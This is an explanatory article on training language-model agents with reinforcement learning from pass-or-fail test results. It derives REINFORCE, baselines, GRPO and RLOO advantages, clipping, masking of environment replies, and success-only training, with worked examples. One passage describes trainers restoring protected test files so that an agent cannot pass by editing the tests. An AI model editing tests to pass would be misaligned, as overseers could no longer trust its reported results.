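# Training language-model agents on pass-or-fail execution results, with penalties for failed runs

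## How an agent's actions are run and scored

Reinforcement learning on execution results trains language-model agents, which are language models that work on a task by issuing commands to a computer. The agent attempts the task, a program checks the outcome, and training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Many versions also make failed attempts less likely. Researchers commonly use the method for software repair, because a project's own tests can serve as the check. They also use it for terminal work and database queries.

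### The training loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Here the policy is the model, so changing its weights changes the policy.

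An agent consists of a language model and a program that can execute what the model writes. In each turn, the model generates reasoning and then a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format that the program can pick out and run. The command runs in an environment, usually a container, which is an isolated copy of a computer's files and software that the trainer can throw away afterwards. Whatever the command prints is the environment reply (called an "observation" in many papers). The program appends this reply to the text, and the model reads everything so far before the next turn. The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens.

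A rollout, also called a run or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a single sequence that begins with the instructions and the task, then alternates between actions and replies until the attempt ends. The model generates only the actions in this sequence.

The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it, as Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) set out in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. A run contains thousands of tokens, and a product of thousands of numbers below 1 is too small to handle. Trainers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

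log-probability of a run = sum of log π(token | everything before it), over the tokens the model wrote

where π stands for the policy. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. The closer the sum is to zero, the likelier the run. To reinforce a run is to change the weights so that this sum rises, and to penalise a run is to make it fall.

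In each round of training, the current model attempts each task in a batch several times. A checker gives every run a score, called the reward. The trainer computes the log-probabilities and adjusts the weights according to the rewards. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

### One repair task, from issue text to reward

*DeepSWE* (2025), from the cloud-computing company Together AI and the Agentica research team, describes this loop in enough detail to follow a single task through it. The two groups started from Qwen3-32B, an openly downloadable model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it a stronger model's solutions. Training took six days on 64 H100 GPUs.

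The roughly 4,500 tasks came from a collection that Jain, Singh and colleagues built for *R2E-Gym* (2025). They started with commits, which are recorded changes to a project, and kept those that touched at most five non-test files and 100 lines of code. For each commit, they rebuilt the project as it stood before the change, then looked for tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. If a commit had no such tests, they generated some. A language model then wrote the issue text from the commit and the test output, with instructions not to name the tests or reveal the solution.

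One of their example issues concerns aiohttp, a Python library for web servers. A developer registers a web address under the name `test.test:test`, which the library's updated rules should allow, but gets a `ValueError` about an incorrect route name. In one possible run on this task, the agent searches the code for the error message, finds the file and line, and opens the file. It writes and runs a short script that registers the address, and gets the same `ValueError`. It then edits the name check, reruns the script without an error, tries a few other names, and submits.

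DeepSWE's agent had four tools. One ran shell commands, one searched files and directories, one viewed and edited files, and one submitted the result and ended the run.

The checker then scores the agent by running a selected sample of the project's tests on the modified code, including tests that the bug had broken and tests that passed before and must still pass. The reward is 1 if all of them pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise. What the model wrote about its own success doesn't affect the reward. In the aiohttp example, an agent that found the right line but mistyped the fix would get 0, the same as an agent that never found the file.

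In each round, DeepSWE ran this procedure on 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, so 512 containers ran in parallel. Other experiments running at the same time brought the total into the thousands, which overloaded and eventually crashed the Docker software that managed the containers. The team had to spread the load over a cluster of machines.

### What the training achieved

The team measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent receives the code and the issue and modifies the code, which unit tests then check. Training works in much the same way. DeepSWE's training set excluded the projects in the benchmark.

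The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, which testers often average over several attempts to reduce noise. DeepSWE's pass@1 rose from 23% to 42.2% after about 200 training steps, and its pass@16 reached 71.0%. The gap between 42.2% and 71.0% comes from tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. A task that it solves 10% of the time adds little to pass@1, but it has about an 81% chance of solving that task at least once in 16 independent attempts. Pass@16 is also the highest success rate possible when picking the best of 16 attempts at each task. Together AI built a selector to pick among the attempts, which reached 59%.

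Those numbers were among the best for open-weight models in July 2025, but newer models score higher. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite scores from the testing firm Vals AI of 97.0% on the same benchmark for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is hard to say how much of that rise reflects skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have leaked into models' training data. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

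The loop has changed much less than the scores. Zhang and colleagues also make eight attempts per task, run more than a thousand containers at once, and use a script that returns 1 or 0 for each software repair. They restore the protected test files before scoring so that an agent cannot pass by editing the tests. Training on a mixture of repair, terminal, office and feature-writing tasks raised the SWE-bench Verified score of Qwen3.8-27B, a model slightly smaller than DeepSWE's, from 70.2% to 79.0%. The method therefore still improves a model that starts out far stronger, though the mixture makes it impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the repair tasks.

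### Why environment replies stay in the context but out of the loss

A recorded run contains both the model's text and the computer's output. In the aiohttp example, the model wrote the search command and the computer returned the list of matches. The list stays in the context because the model needs it to choose its next command, but the trainer leaves it out of the loss, the quantity that training lowers by adjusting the weights. Practitioners call this exclusion masking.

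The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the model's tokens and the probabilities that the computer returns each reply to the command it has just received. Taking logarithms turns this product into one sum for the model plus another for the computer. New weights can change which commands the model issues, but not what a given command prints. The computer's sum therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which the trainer moves the weights, so the trainer can leave it out without losing accuracy.

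If the trainer forgets the mask, the update treats the computer's output as if the model had chosen to write it. After a successful run, the update would push the model to produce file listings and test logs. After a failed run, it would push the model away from predicting the `ValueError`, even though that message accurately reported what happened. For agents that query databases, *ReToolSQL* (2026) warns that without masking, the model would memorise the rows of particular databases. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the size of the gradient when the environment returned unexpected text.

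The trainer feeds the whole recorded run through the model once to get a probability for every token, including the computer's. A list of ones and zeros marks which tokens the model wrote. This list is easy to get wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building it piece by piece during the run, and having the program stop if the list and the run differ in length or if no model token remains.

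A model can still learn from the replies when they are masked out of the reward-based loss. Shrivastava and colleagues kept that masked loss and added a second one, which trains the model to predict the terminal's output whether or not the run succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Qwen3-14B reached a pass@1 of 10.79% with the extra loss, compared with 5.17% after the same training without it. The weight on the extra loss had to stay small, because at four times the chosen weight, some training runs collapsed into commands with predictable, useless output.

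*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea at an earlier stage, when a model imitates recorded runs before reinforcement learning, with more mixed results. After the same reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model that had also learned to predict replies scored 7.2% at pass@1, against 5.6% for the usual method. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored lower than the usual method at pass@1 (11.0% against 12.3%) but higher at pass@16 (27.0% against 23.6%). Both experiments train the model to predict replies without rewarding or punishing it for them, so the case for masking replies in the reward-based loss still holds.

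### What a single bit can and cannot tell the trainer

Executed checks are appealing because nobody has to judge the work. The main alternative is a learned judge, a second model that scores the output. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), checks by compilers and tests are deterministic and independent of any model, while a learned judge can drift as models change. A test suite also costs far less than a human reviewer and can run hundreds of thousands of times.

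Both advantages have limits. Masud and colleagues class tests for short programs as light on computation and tests for whole repositories as heavy. To reduce this load, DeepSWE cut the time limit for tests to five minutes, from the 30 that the official benchmark allows. To check repeatability, Golubev and colleagues ran the tests of their candidate tasks 50 times and removed tasks whose results varied. The variation came mostly from calls to outside services or rounding in arithmetic. A repeatable test can still give the wrong result every time, and that problem needs separate treatment.

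A more basic limitation is that the check provides very little information. A run in DeepSWE's evaluation could last 100 turns, but its reward is one bit. If each of the 200 training steps used one fresh batch of 512 runs, six days on 64 GPUs produced about 100,000 such bits. A reward of 1 does not show which turns mattered, and some may have been unnecessary. A reward of 0 is even less informative, because the agent may have misread the issue, fixed the bug but broken something else, or been too slow. Golubev and colleagues point out that spreading a single score over thousands of tokens makes updates noisy and inefficient.

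Most of the runs available for training can also score zero. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of the runs solved their task. Successful runs are comparatively easy to use, because training aims to make them more likely. Practitioners disagree about how to handle failed runs. Some discard them and train only on the successful ones. Others lower the probability of everything the model wrote in a failed run, including sensible steps. A third group tries to find the faulty steps and penalise only those. DeepSWE penalised failed runs but left out those that hit a time, turn or length limit. Each choice depends on assumptions about what a zero shows and how lowering a run's probability changes the model.

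## How a pass or fail result changes the model

The trainer can use a test result to change how probable each run is. It can't trace a score of 0 back to the weights that caused it, the way it can trace an ordinary prediction error, because no formula connects a test result to the model's weights. Deriving the rule for changing these probabilities shows where the penalty on failed runs comes from.

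### From a test result to a gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the model's average reward over all the runs it might produce on a task. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is simply the probability of passing. For one task:

expected reward = sum over all possible runs of P(run) × R(run)

P(run) is the probability that the run occurs, and R(run) is its reward. A given run gets the same score whatever the weights are, so only P(run) moves when the weights change. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the rate of change with respect to each weight:

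∇ expected reward = sum over all possible runs of R(run) × ∇P(run)

Nobody can compute this sum. It covers every text the model could write, and the trainer has seen perhaps eight of them. A rule from calculus helps here: the gradient of log P is ∇P divided by P, so ∇P equals P × ∇log P. Substituting gives

∇ expected reward = sum over all possible runs of P(run) × R(run) × ∇log P(run)

Each term now carries the run's own probability as a weight, which makes the sum an average over runs that the model generates. The trainer can estimate an average by sampling:

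∇ expected reward = average, over the model's own runs, of R(run) × ∇log π(run)

The last line replaces P with the policy π because, by the masking argument, the computer's replies contribute nothing to the gradient. To make an update, the trainer multiplies the gradient of each sampled run's log-probability by the run's reward, averages the results, and moves the weights a small distance in the direction of the average.

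Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that it suits language models well because the reward comes only at the end and the whole response can be treated as a single action. The method also works for an agent that takes many actions. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) derives a version that multiplies the log-probability of every action in a run by a single score for that run.

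A small example confirms the formula. Suppose a run's result depends on one choice. The agent edits the right file with probability p = 0.25 and passes, for a reward of 1, or edits the wrong file and fails, for a reward of 0. A single adjustable number, the log-odds of choosing the right file, determines p. Raising that number raises p at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.1875. REINFORCE gives the same figure. The log-probability of choosing the right file has a gradient of 1 − p = 0.75, and that of the wrong file has a gradient of −p = −0.25, so the average of reward times gradient is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0 × (−0.25) = 0.1875.

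### What the update does to each token

A language model doesn't produce probabilities directly. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results sum to 1. The log-probability of the sampled token is therefore its own logit minus the logarithm of that total. Differentiating with respect to the logit of any token v gives

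gradient on v's logit = (1 if v was sampled, otherwise 0) − probability of v

The trainer multiplies the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability by the run's score. A positive score raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others. With a negative score, the sampled token's logit falls in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and each other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability.

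For example, a model might choose among three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it samples A and the run's score is −1, the pushes on the three logits are −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. If it samples C with the same score, they are +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. Adding these pushes to the logits in full, a much larger step than a real trainer would take, changes the probabilities as follows.

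| Token | Before | After penalising A | After penalising C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Penalising A, the most likely token, spreads probability over the other tokens, and B gains far more than C. Penalising C, an unlikely token, makes A even more likely. It also lowers B's probability even though B's logit rises, so the penalty makes the correct answer less likely if B is the correct token.

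*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to argue that penalties are gentle. When a token with a probability near 1, such as a routine piece of grammar, appears in a failed response, its probability barely changes. This is also true under the log-probability loss that REINFORCE uses, where a token with probability 0.99 gets a push of only −0.01. But the paper's formula uses the token's probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every push by that probability, so rare tokens get small pushes too. Under the REINFORCE loss, a token with probability 0.01 gets a push of −0.99 when it appears in a failed run.

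Every token in a run shares the run's score, so in the aiohttp example a useful search command gets the same negative multiplier as a mistyped fix. Their updates differ only because the model gave the tokens different probabilities. The three-token example lets each logit change independently, but in a real model all positions share the same weights. Changing a token's probability in one run can therefore change the probabilities of similar tokens in other runs, including successful ones.

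### How a baseline creates penalties

Without a baseline, REINFORCE learns only from successful runs when a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, because a failed run contributes 0 × ∇log π(run) to the update. The trainer can penalise failures by subtracting a baseline, b, from every reward. The difference, R − b, is the run's advantage. With a baseline of 0.25, a pass has an advantage of 0.75 and a failure has an advantage of −0.25, which pushes the failed run's probability down.

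On average, though, this subtraction changes nothing. The probabilities of all possible runs sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. By the same calculus rule as before, the average of ∇log π(run) over the model's own runs is also zero. Subtracting b from every reward adds −b times that average, which is zero. The argument requires that b not depend on the run it applies to and that the runs come from the model in its current state (on-policy training).

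In the file example, with a baseline of 0.25, passes contribute 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.141 to the average and failures contribute 0.75 × (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.047. The total is still 0.1875, but a quarter of the push towards the right file now comes from failed runs.

Trainers subtract a baseline from the reward to make the estimate less noisy. In this example, a single run without a baseline gives an estimate of 0.75 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Using the average reward as the baseline changes these estimates to 0.5625 and 0.0625. The variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047, so the trainer needs fewer than half as many runs for the same precision. The average reward is convenient but not always the best baseline. Here, a baseline of 0.75 would make every run give an estimate of 0.1875, whether it passed or failed.

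Some trainers score runs +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which amounts to choosing a different baseline. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, point out that 2r − 1, where r is the 0/1 reward, is equivalent to using a fixed baseline of 0.5 (the factor of 2 only changes the step size). Conversely, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, observe that subtracting a baseline of −1 from rewards of +1 and −1 turns them into 2 and 0, so failures no longer contribute to the update. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether failures are ignored or penalised.

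### Where the treatment of failures makes a difference

Penalising failures doesn't change the average on-policy gradient, so any argument for or against it must rest on how real training departs from that average. The first departure is noise. Each update uses only a handful of runs per task, and dropping the failures loses the variance reduction shown in the example above.

The proof concerns the best direction from the current weights, but real updates also have a finite size, and two methods that agree on the direction can end up with different weights after many steps. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) analyzes what happens when a policy imitates successful runs perfectly, taking each action as often as it occurred among them. Russo proves that this can't lower the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In one example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5%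 of the time, and the starting policy picks them equally often. Perfect imitation raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

Rewarding a run can raise its log-probability only as far as zero, but penalising it can lower the log-probability indefinitely. Le Roux and colleagues explain that a trainer that keeps penalising the same recorded failures can therefore improve its objective without limit by driving their probabilities towards zero, which eventually damages the model. Sampling new runs from the current model protects against this, because a run that has become very unlikely is rarely sampled and penalised again.

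The proof no longer holds when the runs come from an older version of the model. The average of ∇log π(run) is then no longer zero, so the baseline affects the average update. According to Le Roux and colleagues, a positive baseline pushes the model away from what the older version tended to write, and a negative one pulls it back toward that writing.

Popular methods also normalise the advantages by dividing them by quantities that depend on the results, which changes how much each failure counts.

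### One group of eight runs

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, trains a second model to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), argues that this second model is usually about as large as the first and is hard to train when only the last token of a response gets a score. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

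Suppose an agent attempts a repair task eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting it, which practitioners call mean-centring, gives each pass +0.75 and each failure −0.25. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. For 0/1 rewards this is the square root of (share of passes × share of failures), here √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. (A program that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight, as statisticians often do for samples, would get +1.62 and −0.54.)

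REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each run's reward with the mean reward of the other seven. For a passing run, the other seven include one pass, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. For a failing run, they include two, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Leaving out the run's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the run, as required. Mean-centring breaks this requirement, but harmlessly. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that mean-centred advantages are always the RLOO advantages multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. For eight runs the factor is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

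The table gives the advantages of a pass and a failure for other results, with fixed ±1 scores for comparison.

| Passes out of 8 | GRPO | Mean-centring | RLOO | Fixed ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all −1 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +1.00 / −0.14 | +1 / −1 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +0.86 / −0.29 | +1 / −1 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +1 / −1 |
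| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.29 / −0.86 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.14 / −1.00 | +1 / −1 |
| 8 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all +1 |

With two passes, the six failures share a total of −3.46, which balances the +3.46 on the passes. With six passes, the total is the same but is split between only two failures, so each gets −1.73, three times the penalty for a failure on the harder task. GRPO gives each failure an advantage of −√(passes ÷ failures), so the heaviest penalties fall on rare failures at tasks the model usually solves. This makes sense if the model made a mistake, but the penalty is just as large if a container didn't start or a test gave the wrong result.

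Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each task gets. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for a task equals the standard deviation multiplied by a direction, which points from the average failed run towards the average successful one. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. In a group of eight runs with one pass, the multiplier is 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it. In an evenly split group, it is 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it. GRPO therefore gives the one-pass group two thirds of the weight of the even group, while mean-centring alone gives it less than half. For large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. This curve is steeper near 0 and 1, so a small improvement on a task that the model solves 5% of the time counts more than twice as much as the same improvement on a task it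 solves half the time.

It is unclear whether that is a fault or a benefit. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 tasks, the hardest quarter reached a 99% solve rate with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated task had its own parameter, so progress on one could not disturb another. This may not hold in a language model, where tasks share parameters.

GRPO's original formula also divides by the length of each response. Suppose two runs in the two-pass group failed, one after 2,000 model tokens and the other after 20,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token in the longer run receives a tenth as much penalty as each token in the shorter one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that may make incorrect responses grow longer during training. It proposes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that removes both divisions.

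A method's name is therefore not a reliable guide to how it treats failures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls its algorithm GRPO. Its formula keeps the division by length but subtracts the group average from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a failure in the two-pass group would get −0.25 instead of −0.58.

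### When every run in the group fails

If all eight runs fail, the average reward is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so GRPO's formula would give 0/0. Implementations avoid this by using a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, and the result is 0. The group therefore produces no gradient, and neither does a group of eight passes. For an agent, eight containers may have run for up to 100 turns each without changing the model's weights.

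If the model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, a group of G runs is unanimous (all pass or all fail) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight runs, that is about 10% at a solve rate of 25%, 66% at 5% and 92% at 1%. Calculating from the average solve rate can underestimate the share of unanimous groups. If every task had a 15% solve rate, 27% of groups would be unanimous. If half the tasks were impossible and the other half had a 30% solve rate, the average would still be 15%, but 53% of groups would be unanimous.

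Measurements on mathematics problems show the same pattern. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four responses while training a 9-billion-parameter model on school-level problems. Every response was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in another 14.5%. Based on the model's average accuracy at the start, only 32% of groups would have been expected to be all wrong or all right. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems and found that 44% would give no gradient with groups of eight. Larger groups would lower that share but not to zero, since the model had solved 11% of the problems either never or always in 64 attempts.

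This waste can decide whether training works. With GRPO-style advantages and groups of four, Nie and colleagues' model improved only from 25.5% to 28.4% on the test problems, while with groups of eight it reached 81.7% in the same number of steps. The larger groups also meant more attempts at each problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unanimous groups. Agents may well face a similar problem, since most of their training runs can fail.

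With fixed scores of +1 and −1, by contrast, every run in an all-fail group has an advantage of −1, so the trainer lowers the probability of everything the model wrote in all eight runs. The group has no successful run to reinforce, so the softmax shifts the freed probability mostly to the next most likely alternatives. Whether and how a trainer should learn from such groups is part of the larger argument about penalising failures.

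### Reusing a batch: the importance ratio and clipping

The updates described so far each use fresh runs. But agent runs take a lot of compute, so trainers commonly generate a large batch, split it into parts and make one update per part. After the first update, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the runs.

The standard correction is the importance ratio, a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the generating model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current model gives it 0.10, the ratio is 0.5. The token should count half as much because the current model would write it half as often. A whole run's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, which can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. PPO and GRPO therefore apply the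 ratio to each token separately.

With the ratio included, the trainer maximises ratio × advantage for each token. The gradient of this product is ratio × advantage × ∇log π(token). For fresh runs the ratio is 1, so the gradient reduces to the REINFORCE update.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) added a limit called clipping to stop repeated updates on one batch from moving the model too far. PPO calculates the product twice, once with the actual ratio and once with the ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and keeps the smaller result. A typical ε is 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO uses the same rule.

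Suppose a token from a failed run has an advantage of −0.58, and earlier updates have reduced its probability so that its ratio is 0.7. The unclipped product is 0.7 × (−0.58) = −0.41, and the clipped product is 0.8 × (−0.58) = −0.46. PPO uses the smaller value, −0.46. This value doesn't depend on the token's current probability, so the gradient is zero and the trainer stops lowering that probability.

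If the token has instead become more likely and its ratio is 1.5, the actual product is −0.87 and the clipped one is −0.70. PPO keeps −0.87, so the gradient is 1.5 times its original strength. At a ratio of 10, it would be 10 times as strong. For a negative advantage, then, clipping removes the gradient once the ratio falls below 1 − ε but doesn't limit it when the ratio is large. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, write the failure term of GRPO using the larger of the ratio and 1 − ε, with no upper bound. For a penalised token, PPO's gradient therefore becomes zero only below the clipping range, although Le Roux and colleagues say that it becomes zero anywhere outside the range.

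Schulman and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately. A ratio above 1 on a penalised token means that the model has moved in the wrong direction, and they wanted the objective to reflect that in full. The reverse applies to successes, where the push stops once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε and continues but weakens at low ratios. The push on a success therefore never exceeds 1.2 times its normal size, while the push on a failure has no upper limit. Rare tokens are the most exposed, because a token that goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 10 even though it is still very unlikely.

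Clipping matters more when the model changes more between batches. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues normalised scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without it. Ahmadian and colleagues found almost no effect when they removed clipping from language-model training on human preferences, where it had applied to less than 5% of the loss on average. Their models started from extensive pretraining and changed slowly between updates. Agent training also starts from pretrained models, but its runs are much longer, and the model can change before they finish.

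## The case for learning only from successful runs

The simplest way to handle a failed run is to leave it out of training. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the trainer samples several attempts at each task, runs the tests, and keeps only the attempts that pass. It then trains the model on them, raising the log-probability of every token the model wrote, and samples again from the updated model.

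Making successful runs more likely also makes failed runs less likely, because the probabilities sum to 1. Supporters of learning only from successes can therefore accept that failures are informative. Suppose an agent edits the right file first in 25% of its runs, and 60% of those runs pass. When it starts with the wrong file, it sometimes notices the mistake, and 20% of those runs pass. Its overall success rate is 30%, and half of its passing runs started with the right file. A model that imitated the passing runs perfectly would therefore start with the right file 50% of the time. If nothing else changed, its success rate would rise to 40%, and two more rounds would raise it to 50% and then 56%. After these three rounds without penalties, the agent would start with the wrong file 10% of the time, down from 75%.

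### From reasoning problems to agents

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop to teach GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to reason before answering. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process until accuracy levelled off. Each round restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting. On multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. *STaR* also describes the loop as an approximation to the kind of gradient that REINFORCE uses.

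Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop to human preferences in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Their method generates a dataset before training starts, so the trainer can reuse it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified ReST for pass-or-fail rewards and tested it on mathematics and programming problems. Google's PaLM 2 models improved more when trained on their own correct solutions than on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models overfitted to a small set of problems.

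Training an agent on successful runs often starts with runs from another model. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GPT-4's runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rate was 37.2% after training on all the runs and 46.4% after training on only the successful ones. Further rounds of training on the model's own successes raised it to 52.0%. ETO, another multi-round method, which compares pairs of runs and makes the worse one less likely, reached 42.0%. With about a quarter of the training tasks, however, filtering out GPT-4's failed runs made no difference (39.6% either way), and the two multi-round methods were only a point apart.

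### A loss with a floor

Imitating successful runs has a natural stopping point, whereas repeated penalties on recorded failures can lower log-probabilities indefinitely. If the dataset contains two different passing runs for a task, the best fit gives each a probability of 1/2, for an average log-probability of −0.69. The gradient shrinks to zero as the model approaches that fit.

The floor doesn't protect every probability, though, because a perfect fit to two runs leaves no probability for any other run, including correct solutions the model hasn't yet sampled. Russo shows that perfect imitation of successes tends not to make rare actions common but readily drops actions the model used to take. Repeated rounds of training could therefore stop improving the model if it settles on a poor habit too early. Zelikman et al. and Singh et al. both limited this drift by restarting from the original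 model in each round.

The method fails in a predictable way. Russo proves that the relative gain from imitation at each decision equals the variance of the choices' success rates divided by the square of their mean. In the file example this is 0.03 ÷ 0.09, or one third, which matches the rise in success rate from 30% to 40%. The same quantity measures how far the model's probabilities move. When the choices have little effect on the outcome, imitation barely changes the model, and the trainer can see this by comparing the old and new probabilities, without executing any more runs.

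### Training on text alone

To compute the imitation loss, the trainer feeds a recorded run through the current model and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. It doesn't use the sampler's original token probabilities, which PPO and GRPO need for the importance ratio when they reuse a batch. A success-only trainer can therefore use runs from an earlier version of the model, a commercial model that returns only text, or a person. It can also generate runs on one system and train on another days later. Singh and colleagues argue that separating generation from training makes the method easier to scale to large models.

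Ignoring the sampler's probabilities can still lower accuracy. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on its own correct answers. It averaged 52.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.5% for PPO and 56.3% for GRPO. Adding importance ratios and clipping, still without penalties, raised the success-only result to 56.1%, but adding the ratios without clipping lowered it below 52.3%. Success-only training can therefore come very close to GRPO, but in this experiment it did so only with a version that needs the sampler's probabilities as well as the text. That version learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO overtook it later as the success-only model's answers became less varied.

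### The same first step as REINFORCE

Success-only training may look like a crude substitute for reinforcement learning, but its first step points in the same direction as REINFORCE. Let ρ be the model's success rate. Averaging over passing runs is the same as averaging over all runs with a weight of R/ρ, which is 1/ρ for a pass and 0 for a failure. Therefore

average over passing runs of ∇log π(run) = (1/ρ) × average over all runs of R × ∇log π(run)

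The average on the right is the REINFORCE gradient. Russo states as a lemma that when the runs come from the current model, the two gradients differ only by the factor 1/ρ, which can be absorbed into the learning rate.

The file example confirms this. Raising the log-odds of the right file increases the success rate at a rate of 0.25 × 0.75 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.075 per unit. The imitation gradient is the right file's share among passing runs minus its current share, 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, which equals 0.075 divided by the overall success rate of 0.30. A trainer that takes one step and then collects fresh runs is running REINFORCE with a different step size.

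With several tasks, the factor can also change how much each task counts relative to the others. If the trainer pools all passing runs, every task gets the same factor. If it weights tasks equally regardless of their number of passes, it divides each task's gradient by that task's success rate, so hard tasks count for more than they would with pooling.

After the first step, the two methods' gradients differ because the model has changed and the recorded runs haven't. Once the model chooses the right file 50% of the time, the imitation gradient is zero, since half of the recorded successes started with that file. The REINFORCE gradient is still 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10 in favour of the right file. To continue, the success-only trainer needs new runs. Russo argues that its later steps on the recorded runs move the model towards a fixed target, the successful behaviour of the model that generated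 them, rather than giving faulty estimates of the current gradient, and that reaching this target requires no importance correction.

### Strengthening rare successes

A milder version of this view keeps the penalties but gives successes more weight. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *R3L* that on hard tasks, failures overwhelm the few successes. Penalising a failed run takes probability away from the tokens in it. Without a strong signal from successes, that probability spreads across the vocabulary and makes the model's output more random.

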